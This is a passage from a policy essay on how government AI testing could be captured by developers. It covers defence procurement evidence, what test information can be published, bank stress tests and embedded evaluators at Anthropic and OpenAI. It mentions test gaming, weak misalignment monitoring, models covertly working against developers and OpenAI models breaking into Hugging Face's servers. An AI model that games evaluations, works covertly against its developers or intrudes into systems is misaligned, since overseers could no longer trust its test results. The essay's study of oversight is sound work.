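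The case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, although the public would have paid for the mistake whether or not capture caused it. The companies misled the government, but the Inspector General found no evidence that Pentagon officials had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate, and the navy had its own reasons to want the aircraft.

### What counts of former officials can show

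Many people move between the Pentagon and its suppliers. In fiscal years 1986 and 1987, while companies were competing for the A-12 contract and preparing to build the aircraft, about 6,600 former officers and civilian employees with security clearances were working for defence contractors, according to GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989). GAO's later counts used different definitions, so they don't show whether the number has risen or fallen.

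The most recent of these counts covered people who left the department from 2014 to 2019 and worked for one of 14 large contractors in 2019. Raytheon employed 315 former senior and acquisition officials, the most of any of the 14, according to *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021). The last column of the table is calculated from GAO's figures.

| Group | Left the department | At the 14 contractors in 2019 | Share |
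|---|---|---|---|
| Senior or acquisition officials | 100,660 | 1,718 | 1.7 per cent |
| All other staff | 1,397,222 | 35,314 | 2.5 per cent |

The contractors employed a smaller share of the officials who had been able to do them favours than of other officials. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that they hired people mainly to reward past favours, because the law restricts what some former officials may do, and others may have retired or joined companies outside the 14.

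An earlier count came closer to identifying possible conflicts of interest. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2006, 52 contractors employed 2,435 former officials whose new jobs were subject to restrictions. At least 422 of them could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on the very contracts they had overseen. GAO said this didn't imply any violations.

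A single corrupt official can matter more than hundreds of honest ones. Darleen Druyun, a senior air force buyer, agreed to an inflated price in a deal with Boeing for tanker aircraft and gave the company confidential information about a competitor, in return for a well-paid job. A count like GAO's would not distinguish Druyun from an engineer who had never dealt with a contractor's sales staff, and outsiders will find it harder to tell them apart when the contracts are classified.

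### What investors expect from an appointment

Economists have also studied people who move from companies into the Pentagon. Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, looked at how share prices reacted when presidents chose company executives, directors, advisers or employees for Pentagon posts that need the Senate's approval. They covered six administrations, from the first President Bush to Obama, and measured the "abnormal return" on the day of each announcement:

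abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe how the share moved with the market beforehand. If a share that normally moves exactly with the market gains 1.3 per cent on a day when the market gains 0.5 per cent, its abnormal return is 0.8 per cent.

In the 2012 draft, Luechinger and Moser found an average abnormal return of 0.82 per cent across 85 appointments, or about $82 million for a company worth $10 billion. Shares also rose by 0.79 per cent when a company hired a former appointee, although that result was statistically weaker. The gains from appointments remained after the researchers adjusted for the performance of other companies in the industry, so industry-wide good news doesn't fully explain them. The effect disappeared when they repeated the calculation for earlier dates on which nothing had been announced.

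Investors evidently expected the companies to benefit. They may have expected favours, but an appointee might also honestly prefer a former employer's product after years of working on it. Investors may also infer from an appointee's former company which kinds of weapon the administration wants to buy. Or they may be wrong about how much influence an appointee will have. Luechinger and Moser also cite research on Vice President Cheney, a former defense secretary, which found that the share prices of companies connected to him didn't react significantly to important news about him or his health.

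Appointees are supposed to stay out of decisions about their former employers, but the rules allow exceptions. Donald Winter, a Northrop Grumman executive who became navy secretary, got a waiver that let him take part in decisions involving the company. To show that such a decision was biased, an investigator would need to know which alternatives the official rejected and why, and share prices don't provide that information.

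### Fewer suppliers

John Deutch advised the defence company Martin Marietta before joining the Pentagon. As a Pentagon official, he approved a rule that let the department cover some of the costs of company mergers. He later approved Martin Marietta's merger with Lockheed, which eventually cost the department more than $1 billion. His decisions look suspicious, although the Pentagon was already encouraging its suppliers to merge because defence budgets were shrinking after the Cold War.

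Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, used this wave of mergers to study what happens when the government has fewer suppliers. The five largest contractors' share of defence contract spending grew from 21.7 per cent in 1990 to 31.3 per cent in 2000. The mergers affected some products much more than others, so Carril and Duggan could compare 97 product markets between 1985 and 2001.

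They measured concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. If two companies with 10 per cent of a market each merge, their contribution doubles from 0.02 (0.1² + 0.1²) to 0.04 (0.2²). Carril and Duggan estimated that a merger of this size would have two effects:

- The share of spending that went to contracts with no competition or only one bidder would rise by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent.
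- The share that went to "cost-plus" contracts, in which the government pays the company's costs and adds a profit, would rise by about 5 points, from an average of 15 per cent.

Federal officials regard both kinds of contract as more likely to waste money. But Carril and Duggan didn't find that the mergers raised costs. Spending fell in the more concentrated markets relative to the others, and companies' major weapons programmes didn't become noticeably more expensive after they merged. The estimated increase for those programmes was about 1 per cent, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a 9 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise, so it is not strong evidence that mergers are harmless.

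Carril and Duggan think the government's power as a buyer kept prices down, since the government is often a weapons company's only customer. This power would protect the government less in AI, where developers have many other customers and can manage without any one agency's business. The NSA used Mythos Preview during the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which suggests that an agency may need a developer more than the developer needs the agency.

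### When advertising a contract backfires

Publicity doesn't always lead to better work. Since 2001, federal agencies have generally had to advertise contracts online if they expect them to cost more than $25,000. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) studied about 86,000 defence contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. Contracts just below and just above the threshold should be similar, except that agencies advertise more of those above it, so a sudden difference in results at the threshold is probably due to advertising. The researchers also corrected for officials who kept contracts just under $25,000 to avoid the rule.

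Advertising a contract brought in about 60 per cent more bids and cut the price by about 6 per cent, but it also made cost overruns 7 per cent more likely and delays 8 per cent more likely. These increases were mainly in services and complicated purchases, where it is difficult to write down in advance everything the supplier must do. Most of the increase occurred because advertising attracted bidders that offered low prices but were worse at doing the work, and officials nearly always have to accept the lowest bid that meets the requirements for contracts of this size.

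The researchers estimated that the department could save about $104 million a year by advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones. Officials would then have a reason to deal privately with suppliers they know when the work is hard to specify. That would also make it easier to favour a friend, and the researchers found that officials did prefer their existing suppliers, even after accounting for price and overruns.

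This is evidence against the idea that more publicity always improves an agency's decisions. An agency that advertised for outside testers of AI models and hired the cheapest could get worse tests. But the study offers little evidence about publishing an agency's findings, which is different from advertising a contract. Publishing suppliers' past performance might even reduce the problem, if officials were allowed to consider it.

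The study also provides little evidence about secret programmes, because agencies needn't advertise a contract if doing so would compromise national security. Carril and Duggan's data also leave out confidential contracts, so neither study can compare classified programmes with unclassified ones. But openness doesn't guarantee that costs won't rise. The major programmes in Carril and Duggan's study had to report their costs to Congress regularly, yet a programme's costs grew by more than 10 per cent in about one year in seven.

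Secret and open programmes would be difficult to compare fairly because the military often classifies its most novel weapons, which would be hard to build on time anyway. Researchers with clearance could instead study programmes that left special access partway through development. They could check whether official cost forecasts became more accurate after more people could read them, and whether forecasts changed similarly in programmes of similar age that stayed secret.

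### When the tester is also a customer

Three days after signing the order on AI testing, Trump issued a memorandum on the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. It also directs the NSA and others to help AI companies protect their data centres and technology, which could include joint testing and research. The NSA therefore has to judge some of the companies it buys from and helps to protect.

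These jobs overlap in the NSA's dealings with Anthropic, which has reportedly placed engineers inside the agency. If NSA staff want the next version of Mythos quickly, they have a reason to avoid quarrelling with the company, much as navy officers did over the A-12.

Being a customer can also make an agency a better judge. People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a short test would miss, and they have good reason to care if the model is unreliable. But this self-interest protects the public less in AI than in weapons. The navy ignored the warnings even though it would have suffered from a bad aircraft. A model that the NSA clears could later help criminals attack hospitals while still working well for the NSA.

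The A-12's problems also had to come out eventually, because everyone involved could see that the aircraft hadn't flown by June 1990. AI testing has no equivalent deadline, because a model can go on sale on time and outsiders may never learn that testers had doubts about it.

One remedy is to separate the people who test a model from those who want to use it. The Pentagon's operational test office is already separate from the managers of its weapons programmes. AI testers could report to someone whose work doesn't depend on the model, and they could keep control of their notes even when a developer has to check them for trade secrets. The A-12 case suggests that they would also need a way to bypass a superior who doesn't want to hear a warning.

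The blind review suggested earlier as a test for favouritism could also show whether this conflict affects the NSA's judgement, if the second group of experts uses none of the models. If the NSA was consistently more lenient than that group towards models it used, but not towards the others, being a customer probably affected its decisions. If it was harsher towards those models, it may have wanted to keep them to itself.

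## What can be published without helping attackers?

Attackers and overseers mostly want different information from an AI test. An attacker wants working exploits, while an overseer wants to know whether officials applied the same threshold to every developer. So an agency can decide who may see each piece of information.

A government that tests frontier models has at least four options for disclosing the results: it can share them with the public, with legislators who have security clearance, with cleared outside experts who can repeat the tests, or with no one. It can also delay publication until a developer has fixed a flaw. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) accepts targeted restrictions on details that could help with a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.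 Whether to publish the criteria is a harder question than the paper suggests, because developers could use them to game the test.

### Seven kinds of information

Once a model is on sale, attackers gain almost nothing from learning that it was reviewed. Before then, a foreign intelligence service might infer from the review that the developer has something worth stealing, so the reviewing agency could wait until the release to disclose it. Knowing only that a review took place hardly raises the detection probability, the chance that an outsider discovers a favour. But outsiders need a full list of reviewed models, including those officials cleared without conditions. Publishing enforcement orders against banks, for example, didn't reveal the cases in which regulators had decided not to act.

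A threshold, such as success in half of all attempts to attack a simulated network, wouldn't help anyone break into a real one. But a developer could use the exact figure to game the test, so the agency could publish the kind of ability that worries it and give the figure only to a congressional committee. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the threshold document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. When the agency eventually released the document, outsiders could check that officials hadn't moved the threshold to suit a favourite. (The document would need some random text, so that nobody could work out the figure by testing likely ones.)

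The test method is the most dangerous thing to publish, but it is also where testers can most easily hide leniency. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts at an attack. The chance that it fails every time is less than 3 per cent if testers let it try ten times, but 34 per cent if they let it try only three times. A tester who wanted to help the developer could stop early and truthfully report no successes. Only someone who sees the tasks can judge whether they were a fair test, but the agency could safely publish the number of attempts, the hours testers spent and whether the developer had removed the model's safeguards.

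Attackers who see a model's score on a simulated network learn only that the model is good at hacking, which its developer may have announced already. Publishing scores for named models, as AISI does, makes favouritism much more likely to be detected if outsiders can compare the scores with the threshold and the decision. Group averages, like those in the Kimi K3 assessment, are much less useful because favouritism means treating one company better than another.

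Publishing a decision to delay an unreleased model gives attackers little useful information. If the model is already on sale, they may infer from a sudden restriction that somebody has found a way round its safeguards. This could justify a short wait before officials announce the restriction, although customers will notice at once if a popular model disappears. Outsiders can use published decisions to compare how long officials delayed different models, but they can't tell from the length of a delay whether it was right.

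The full reasons for a decision may describe an exploit, so the agency could show them to cleared overseers and give the public a summary. Written reasons raise the chance of detecting capture because an official who has explained why one model could go ahead may struggle to explain why a similar one couldn't. Officials may respond by writing vaguely, but even a vague official summary would be a useful check on the developer's account, given how much drug companies left out of their press releases about FDA rejections.

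Conflicts of interest are probably the safest of the seven to publish. Attackers gain nothing from knowing that an agency uses the model it is testing, or that the developer has lent the agency engineers or computing power. Naming individual testers could expose them to foreign spies, but the agency could say how many used to work for the developer. Overseers could use these disclosures to decide which reviews to check first, though the disclosures wouldn't show whether a finding had been softened.

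### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposed judging the American framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
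- What will the public learn, and when?

On the last question, she wants annual figures for how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. She also wants unclassified summaries for Congress and prompt public notice of each restriction on a model, with the reason for it. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. Almost none of this would help an attacker. But readers couldn't detect favouritism from annual totals unless the models were named, and notices about restrictions would leave out the models that officials let through.

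Published criteria for early access would do more, because a bank that officials had turned away could compare itself with a rival they had accepted, and would have a strong motive to complain.

De Mooy's answers on time limits and appeals mainly protect developers. She wants release to follow automatically when a model's review runs out of time, unless officials cite a legal power to restrict it. This would make it harder for officials to extract concessions by threatening an endless review. But a tester could help a developer by deliberately working slowly. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found a similar weakness in a plan OpenAI published in June, which would let developers release their models if CAISI didn't finish testing in time. Outsiders could spot this tactic more easily if the agency had to list the tests it hadn't finished.

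Appeals are also one-sided, because a developer could challenge a decision to hold its model but nobody could challenge a decision to let one through. In Leaver's model of electricity regulation, complaints that came only from the company made regulators too generous. De Mooy asks for written reasons for every outcome, including a decision to let a model proceed, which would partly correct for this. Those reasons would have little effect unless a congressional committee read them.

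To make clear which models are covered, De Mooy suggests that the US government could publish the level of automated hacking ability that triggers a review and keep its tests classified. She draws on the example of export controls. For decades, the government has published technical limits for products such as encryption software and computer hardware so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

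The comparison with encryption works only up to a point. A company knows the length of its encryption keys because it chose them, but it may not know how well a model can hack until someone tests it, and the result depends on the test. Computing power is easier to measure in advance. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would cover models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵.

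De Mooy acknowledges that developers can stay below a computing-power threshold, or make a model more capable with additional training that uses little computing power. So she would use the threshold only as a screen, alongside tests of what the model can do. Publishing the threshold would help outsiders tell whether officials should have reviewed a model, but not whether they ignored a worrying result, which is the greater danger if developers have captured the agency.

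### What banks' stress tests reveal about gaming

American bank regulators have long published test results without publishing the full method. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. In the 2013 scenario, unemployment rose to 12 per cent and share prices fell by more than half. The Fed expects a bank that falls below the required capital level to raise more capital or pay its shareholders less.

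Regulators first published bank stress test results in 2009, during the financial crisis, including each large bank's projected losses and any shortfall in capital. Dogra and Rhee (2017) explain that one goal of stress tests is to make investors more willing to put money into banks by reducing their uncertainty. Congress later required the Fed to publish results.

Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, described another benefit, more relevant to capture. If regulators commit to publishing the results, depositors have less reason to fear that regulators will hide bad news to protect a bank. They thought the 2009 US test might have succeeded largely because regulators had said in advance what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it failed. They wrote that Europe's first tests, in 2010, lacked credibility. But the two banking systems differed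 in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of publishing results.

They also described four drawbacks. Banks may find it harder to insure each other against losses once everyone knows which banks are weak, and traders may do less research of their own, so regulators learn less from share prices. Neither problem has a close equivalent in AI testing, but the other two, overreaction and gaming, might.

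Investors who care about what other investors will do tend to rely too heavily on an official result, because they know that everyone else has seen it. Goldstein and Sapra used a model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which the weight an investor gives to private information is

β(1 − r) / (β(1 − r) + α)

Here β is the precision of the private information, α is the precision of the public information, and r is how much the investor wants to act like everyone else. If both kinds of information are equally precise and r is 0, each gets half the weight. If r rises to 0.5, private information gets a third.

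AI customers have less reason to copy each other than depositors do in a bank run. Still, a hospital might choose a model with a good government score because it expects other hospitals to do the same, and pay too little attention to its own tests. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing the limits of its tests alongside the scores.

The remaining problem is that banks might game the test by choosing loans that do well in it but are worse in the long run. This would get easier as they learned how the Fed's models worked. If every bank copied those models, they would all miss the same risks. Goldstein and Sapra recommended against disclosing the models' full specification so that banks would be less likely to "study to the test". The research they cited on short-sighted behaviour came from a laboratory experiment with financial managers and from companies that issue frequent profit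 forecasts, not from stress tests.

The Fed has since reconsidered how much to publish. In 2020 it planned not to publish individual banks' results from special tests on the effects of Covid-19. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, objected that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure".

GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in October 2025 to seek comments on a plan to release the models themselves for the first time, and that critics feared gaming. The plan would also let the public comment on each year's scenarios and on material changes to the models (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). By early February 2026, the Fed had settled that year's scenarios, but the wider plan was still open for comment. The Fed ran its earlier tests without publishing the full models,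 so those tests can't show how much gaming full publication would cause.

Hintze (2026) reported that the largest banks had long wanted this change, and that a 2024 lawsuit over volatile and sometimes unjust results had prompted it. The banks' complaint is fair, since they can't easily show that a secret model is wrong. But publishing a method mainly helps the firms that take the test, while publishing results helps outsiders judge the regulator. AI developers might likewise press an agency to show them its methods but keep their results private. Cleared evaluators could check the tests for errors without giving developers the tasks.

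Gaming is also a more serious risk in AI than in banking. A developer that games a hacking test may leave its model just as dangerous, while a bank that games a stress test may still have to hold at least some extra capital, which protects depositors.

### What disclosure laws require

Several laws and bills already divide information about AI risks between the public and the government. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American draft in June 2026 and introduced its successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

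| Rule | What developers publish | What only the government receives | Protection from information requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | The state's public records law exempts these reports |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | A safety framework, with redactions | Reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours | The state's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets |
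| **EU code of practice** | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where they help to assess or reduce systemic risks | Full frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission can refuse requests that would harm public security or, in most cases, commercial interests |
| **Great American draft** | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with the results of risk assessments | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and of risks from internal use | The transparency section adds no exemption, so officials would probably rely on existing ones |
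| **FRONTIER Act** | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Incident reports within 72 hours, regular summaries of internal risks and unredacted copies of documents that developers redact | The transparency section adds no exemption |

These requirements fall mainly on developers and wouldn't make the NSA publish its thresholds, scores or decisions. Both federal bills would require an annual report to Congress on safety incidents, but officials would have to combine the information and remove the names, so legislators couldn't use it to check how an agency had treated a particular developer. De Mooy sees the Great American draft as an attempt to fill the accountability gap left by the executive order, but these provisions do little to fill it for government testing.

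Developers' own reports can still help outsiders notice leniency. If a developer reported that its model could break into most simulated networks and officials then cleared it without conditions, journalists and rivals could ask why. Under either federal bill, a developer that knowingly misled the public in such a report could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

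But developers would decide what to redact. Khan objected to this in OpenAI's plan, whose permitted reasons for redaction were "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She wanted developers to file a complete copy with a regulator, and somebody to settle disputes over what they had left out. The Great American draft would only make developers keep the redacted information for five years, while the FRONTIER Act would also make them send a complete copy to the Commerce Department. Sending a copy would help if a developer were hiding something from officials, but not if officials were helping to hide it.

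Both bills would also let state attorneys general receive incident reports. An attorney general from the opposing party would have a motive to expose leniency, while officials in Washington might not.

An exception in the FRONTIER Act would let a developer postpone its public report on a model while customers used the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, provided it sent the report to the Commerce Department. An agency such as the NSA could therefore use a powerful new model before the public knew anything about its risks. The exception is reasonable for a secret defensive project, but it would also hide a conflict of interest if the same agency were testing the model.

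Outsiders also need reports they can compare. Khan points out that the state laws, the EU code and CAISI's work don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A single federal law could fix this, and the FRONTIER Act calls for machine-readable summaries. However, the Great American draft might override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Khan warns that if Congress displaced state laws before the federal system was ready, neither would work in the meantime.

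### A 21-day delay

Suppose a developer, Northlake, plans to release a model called Heron. The agency's threshold is five successful attacks in ten attempts on a simulated company network. Heron succeeds seven times, so the agency asks Northlake to delay the release by 21 days while Northlake adds safeguards. The table shows what each audience could receive under a scheme more open than the current American one.

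| Audience | Information about Heron | Favouritism it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| **The public** | The 21-day delay and a short reason, the number of attempts and the agency's ties to Northlake, then the score after release | A much longer delay for another model with a similar score |
| **A cleared congressional committee** | The exact threshold, the score, the full reasons and records of Northlake's contacts with officials | A threshold that officials moved, or a delay that they shortened after Northlake complained |
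| **Cleared evaluators** | The tasks, the tools, the full record of the test and access to Heron | A weak test that understated what Heron could do |
| **Rival developers** | The same as the public, plus any general guidance that Northlake received | Worse treatment of their own models, or a score that doesn't fit Heron's behaviour once it is on sale |

Officials who wanted to help Northlake could do so in several ways. If testers stopped after three unsuccessful attempts, the committee would see a low score and a decision that seemed sensible, but the evaluators could repeat the test and find that Heron was dangerous. If officials raised the threshold to eight, the evaluators would find nothing wrong with the score, but the committee would notice the change if it had a dated copy of the old threshold.

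Northlake's rivals have the skill to spot a suspicious score and a strong motive to report it. They also gain if Northlake gets into trouble, so someone neutral would have to check their complaints. Giving them Heron's tasks or design would help them game their own tests or copy Northlake's work.

The same disclosures would be required even if officials had cleared Heron at once. Otherwise, finding nothing wrong would leave the least evidence, even though it is the most valuable favour an agency can do for a developer.

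No single audience needs a high chance of catching a favour. Suppose the public has a 10 per cent chance, the committee 15 per cent and the evaluators 20 per cent. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 0.39

In the earlier invented example, the official held firm once the detection probability exceeded one in three, so these weak checks would be enough together. They would not be enough if publicity raised the developer's loss from an adverse finding above about $116 million, compared with $100 million in the example.

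The sum also overstates the protection if the checks aren't independent. If the agency writes both the public notice and the committee's briefing, one misleading account could defeat both checks. The evaluators could still catch the problem if they can run the test themselves and don't depend on the agency or Northlake for their next job.

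## Can independent evaluators stand in for public scrutiny?

An outside evaluator can study evidence that would be dangerous to publish and then tell the public what it means. People who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator, so it matters who chose and paid the evaluator, what it could see, who could stop it from publishing, and whether anyone checked its work.

The evaluators now working inside AI companies check the developers, not the officials who regulate them. They can expose a lenient agency only indirectly, for instance by publishing a worrying finding about a model it has just cleared.

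### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required plants that could pollute heavily to get a yearly audit from a private firm, which measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment in which they worked with the regulator to try a different system.

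They randomly picked 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

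Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements found that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

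Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour, not that the new system attracted more honest people.

However, the experiment tested random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, along with a fixed fee that was higher than what plants usually paid. The bonus for accuracy began later, but it applied to every plant in the new system, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes that year. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement.

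The reform didn't rely on publishing the audits. A plant could no longer replace an auditor it disliked, and an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught. This is some evidence that cleared evaluators could replace part of the public scrutiny of AI testing. But two measurements of the dust from a chimney can give roughly the same number, whereas two teams could spend months inside an AI developer and honestly disagree. The plants also had a reason to respond to a bad audit, because the regulator could close the worst polluters.

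### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit ratings are public, but this didn't stop rating agencies from favouring the companies that paid them. Agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these grades. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) waited until 1974, so for a few years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

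In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was in bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

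Having issuers pay for ratings may also have a benefit. In a 2014 study of the same switch, Samuel Bonsall found that ratings became more informative when issuers paid, perhaps because the companies shared more private information. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, since the developer that gives them the most access also has the most influence over them.

A second evaluator with different incentives can help. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings became more accurate after Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that investors pay, began to rate the same companies.

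### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. The next month, the company announced that it had started giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead study the information and publish their conclusions, with what evidence they could.

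Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

Anthropic's criteria require that an evaluator hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to do well on financial independence. It announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, although developers have also provided it with access and tokens, the units in which they measure the use of their models. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because a team working inside a company needs that company's permission for nearly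 everything it sees.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the independence rules for company auditors, which are strict about personal relationships. Kwak called influence through such ties cultural capture.

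Gyges also made a stronger objection, that the comparison with banks fails because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't withdraw. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, a developer that dislikes its evaluators can end the arrangement. Doing so after a public promise would embarrass the company, which gives METR some protection as long as people are paying attention.

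### What the private evidence changed

METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. In August 2026, Anthropic produced a report on the risks from its own models and left some material out of the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

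Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, rather than because the safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

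The withheld examples didn't reverse METR's overall conclusion, but they made one of the reasons for it less convincing. If monitoring is weak, the risk stays low only until the models become more capable. Someone who read only the public report could have agreed with Anthropic about July's models and been too confident about the next ones.

METR did this review before its team moved in, and Anthropic could veto it or redact any part. The company redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. Anthropic therefore tolerated criticism on that occasion. But the public would never see a review that a developer had blocked, and evaluators who know that a developer can veto their review may soften it in advance.

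In November, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the factor could plausibly be higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

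The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that evaluators who see more confidential information may be able to explain less of their reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from this November assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. The October review, by contrast, was subject to a veto but appeared without redactions.

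Independent evaluators can at least tell readers whether a company's redactions are reasonable. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report, and METR reviewed what the company had left out of the public version. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with several developers, the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. This gave them a lot of control over the evidence but not over METR's opinion.

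Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors apply agreed rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If so, other researchers need to see that evidence, because a second opinion based only on METR's conclusion is of little use.

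A trusted evaluator could replace public scrutiny more easily for the hacking tests that the US government runs than for predictions about misalignment. In those tests, a model either takes over a simulated network or fails to, and a second team can repeat the attempt.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September, after his company's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

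| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models covertly work against their developers, with six staff over four months | Can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and can't publish what employees reveal unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
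| **Transluce** | OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models, to monitor training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns |

Apollo agreed that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affected its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find other proof, Apollo must leave the claim out. It can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

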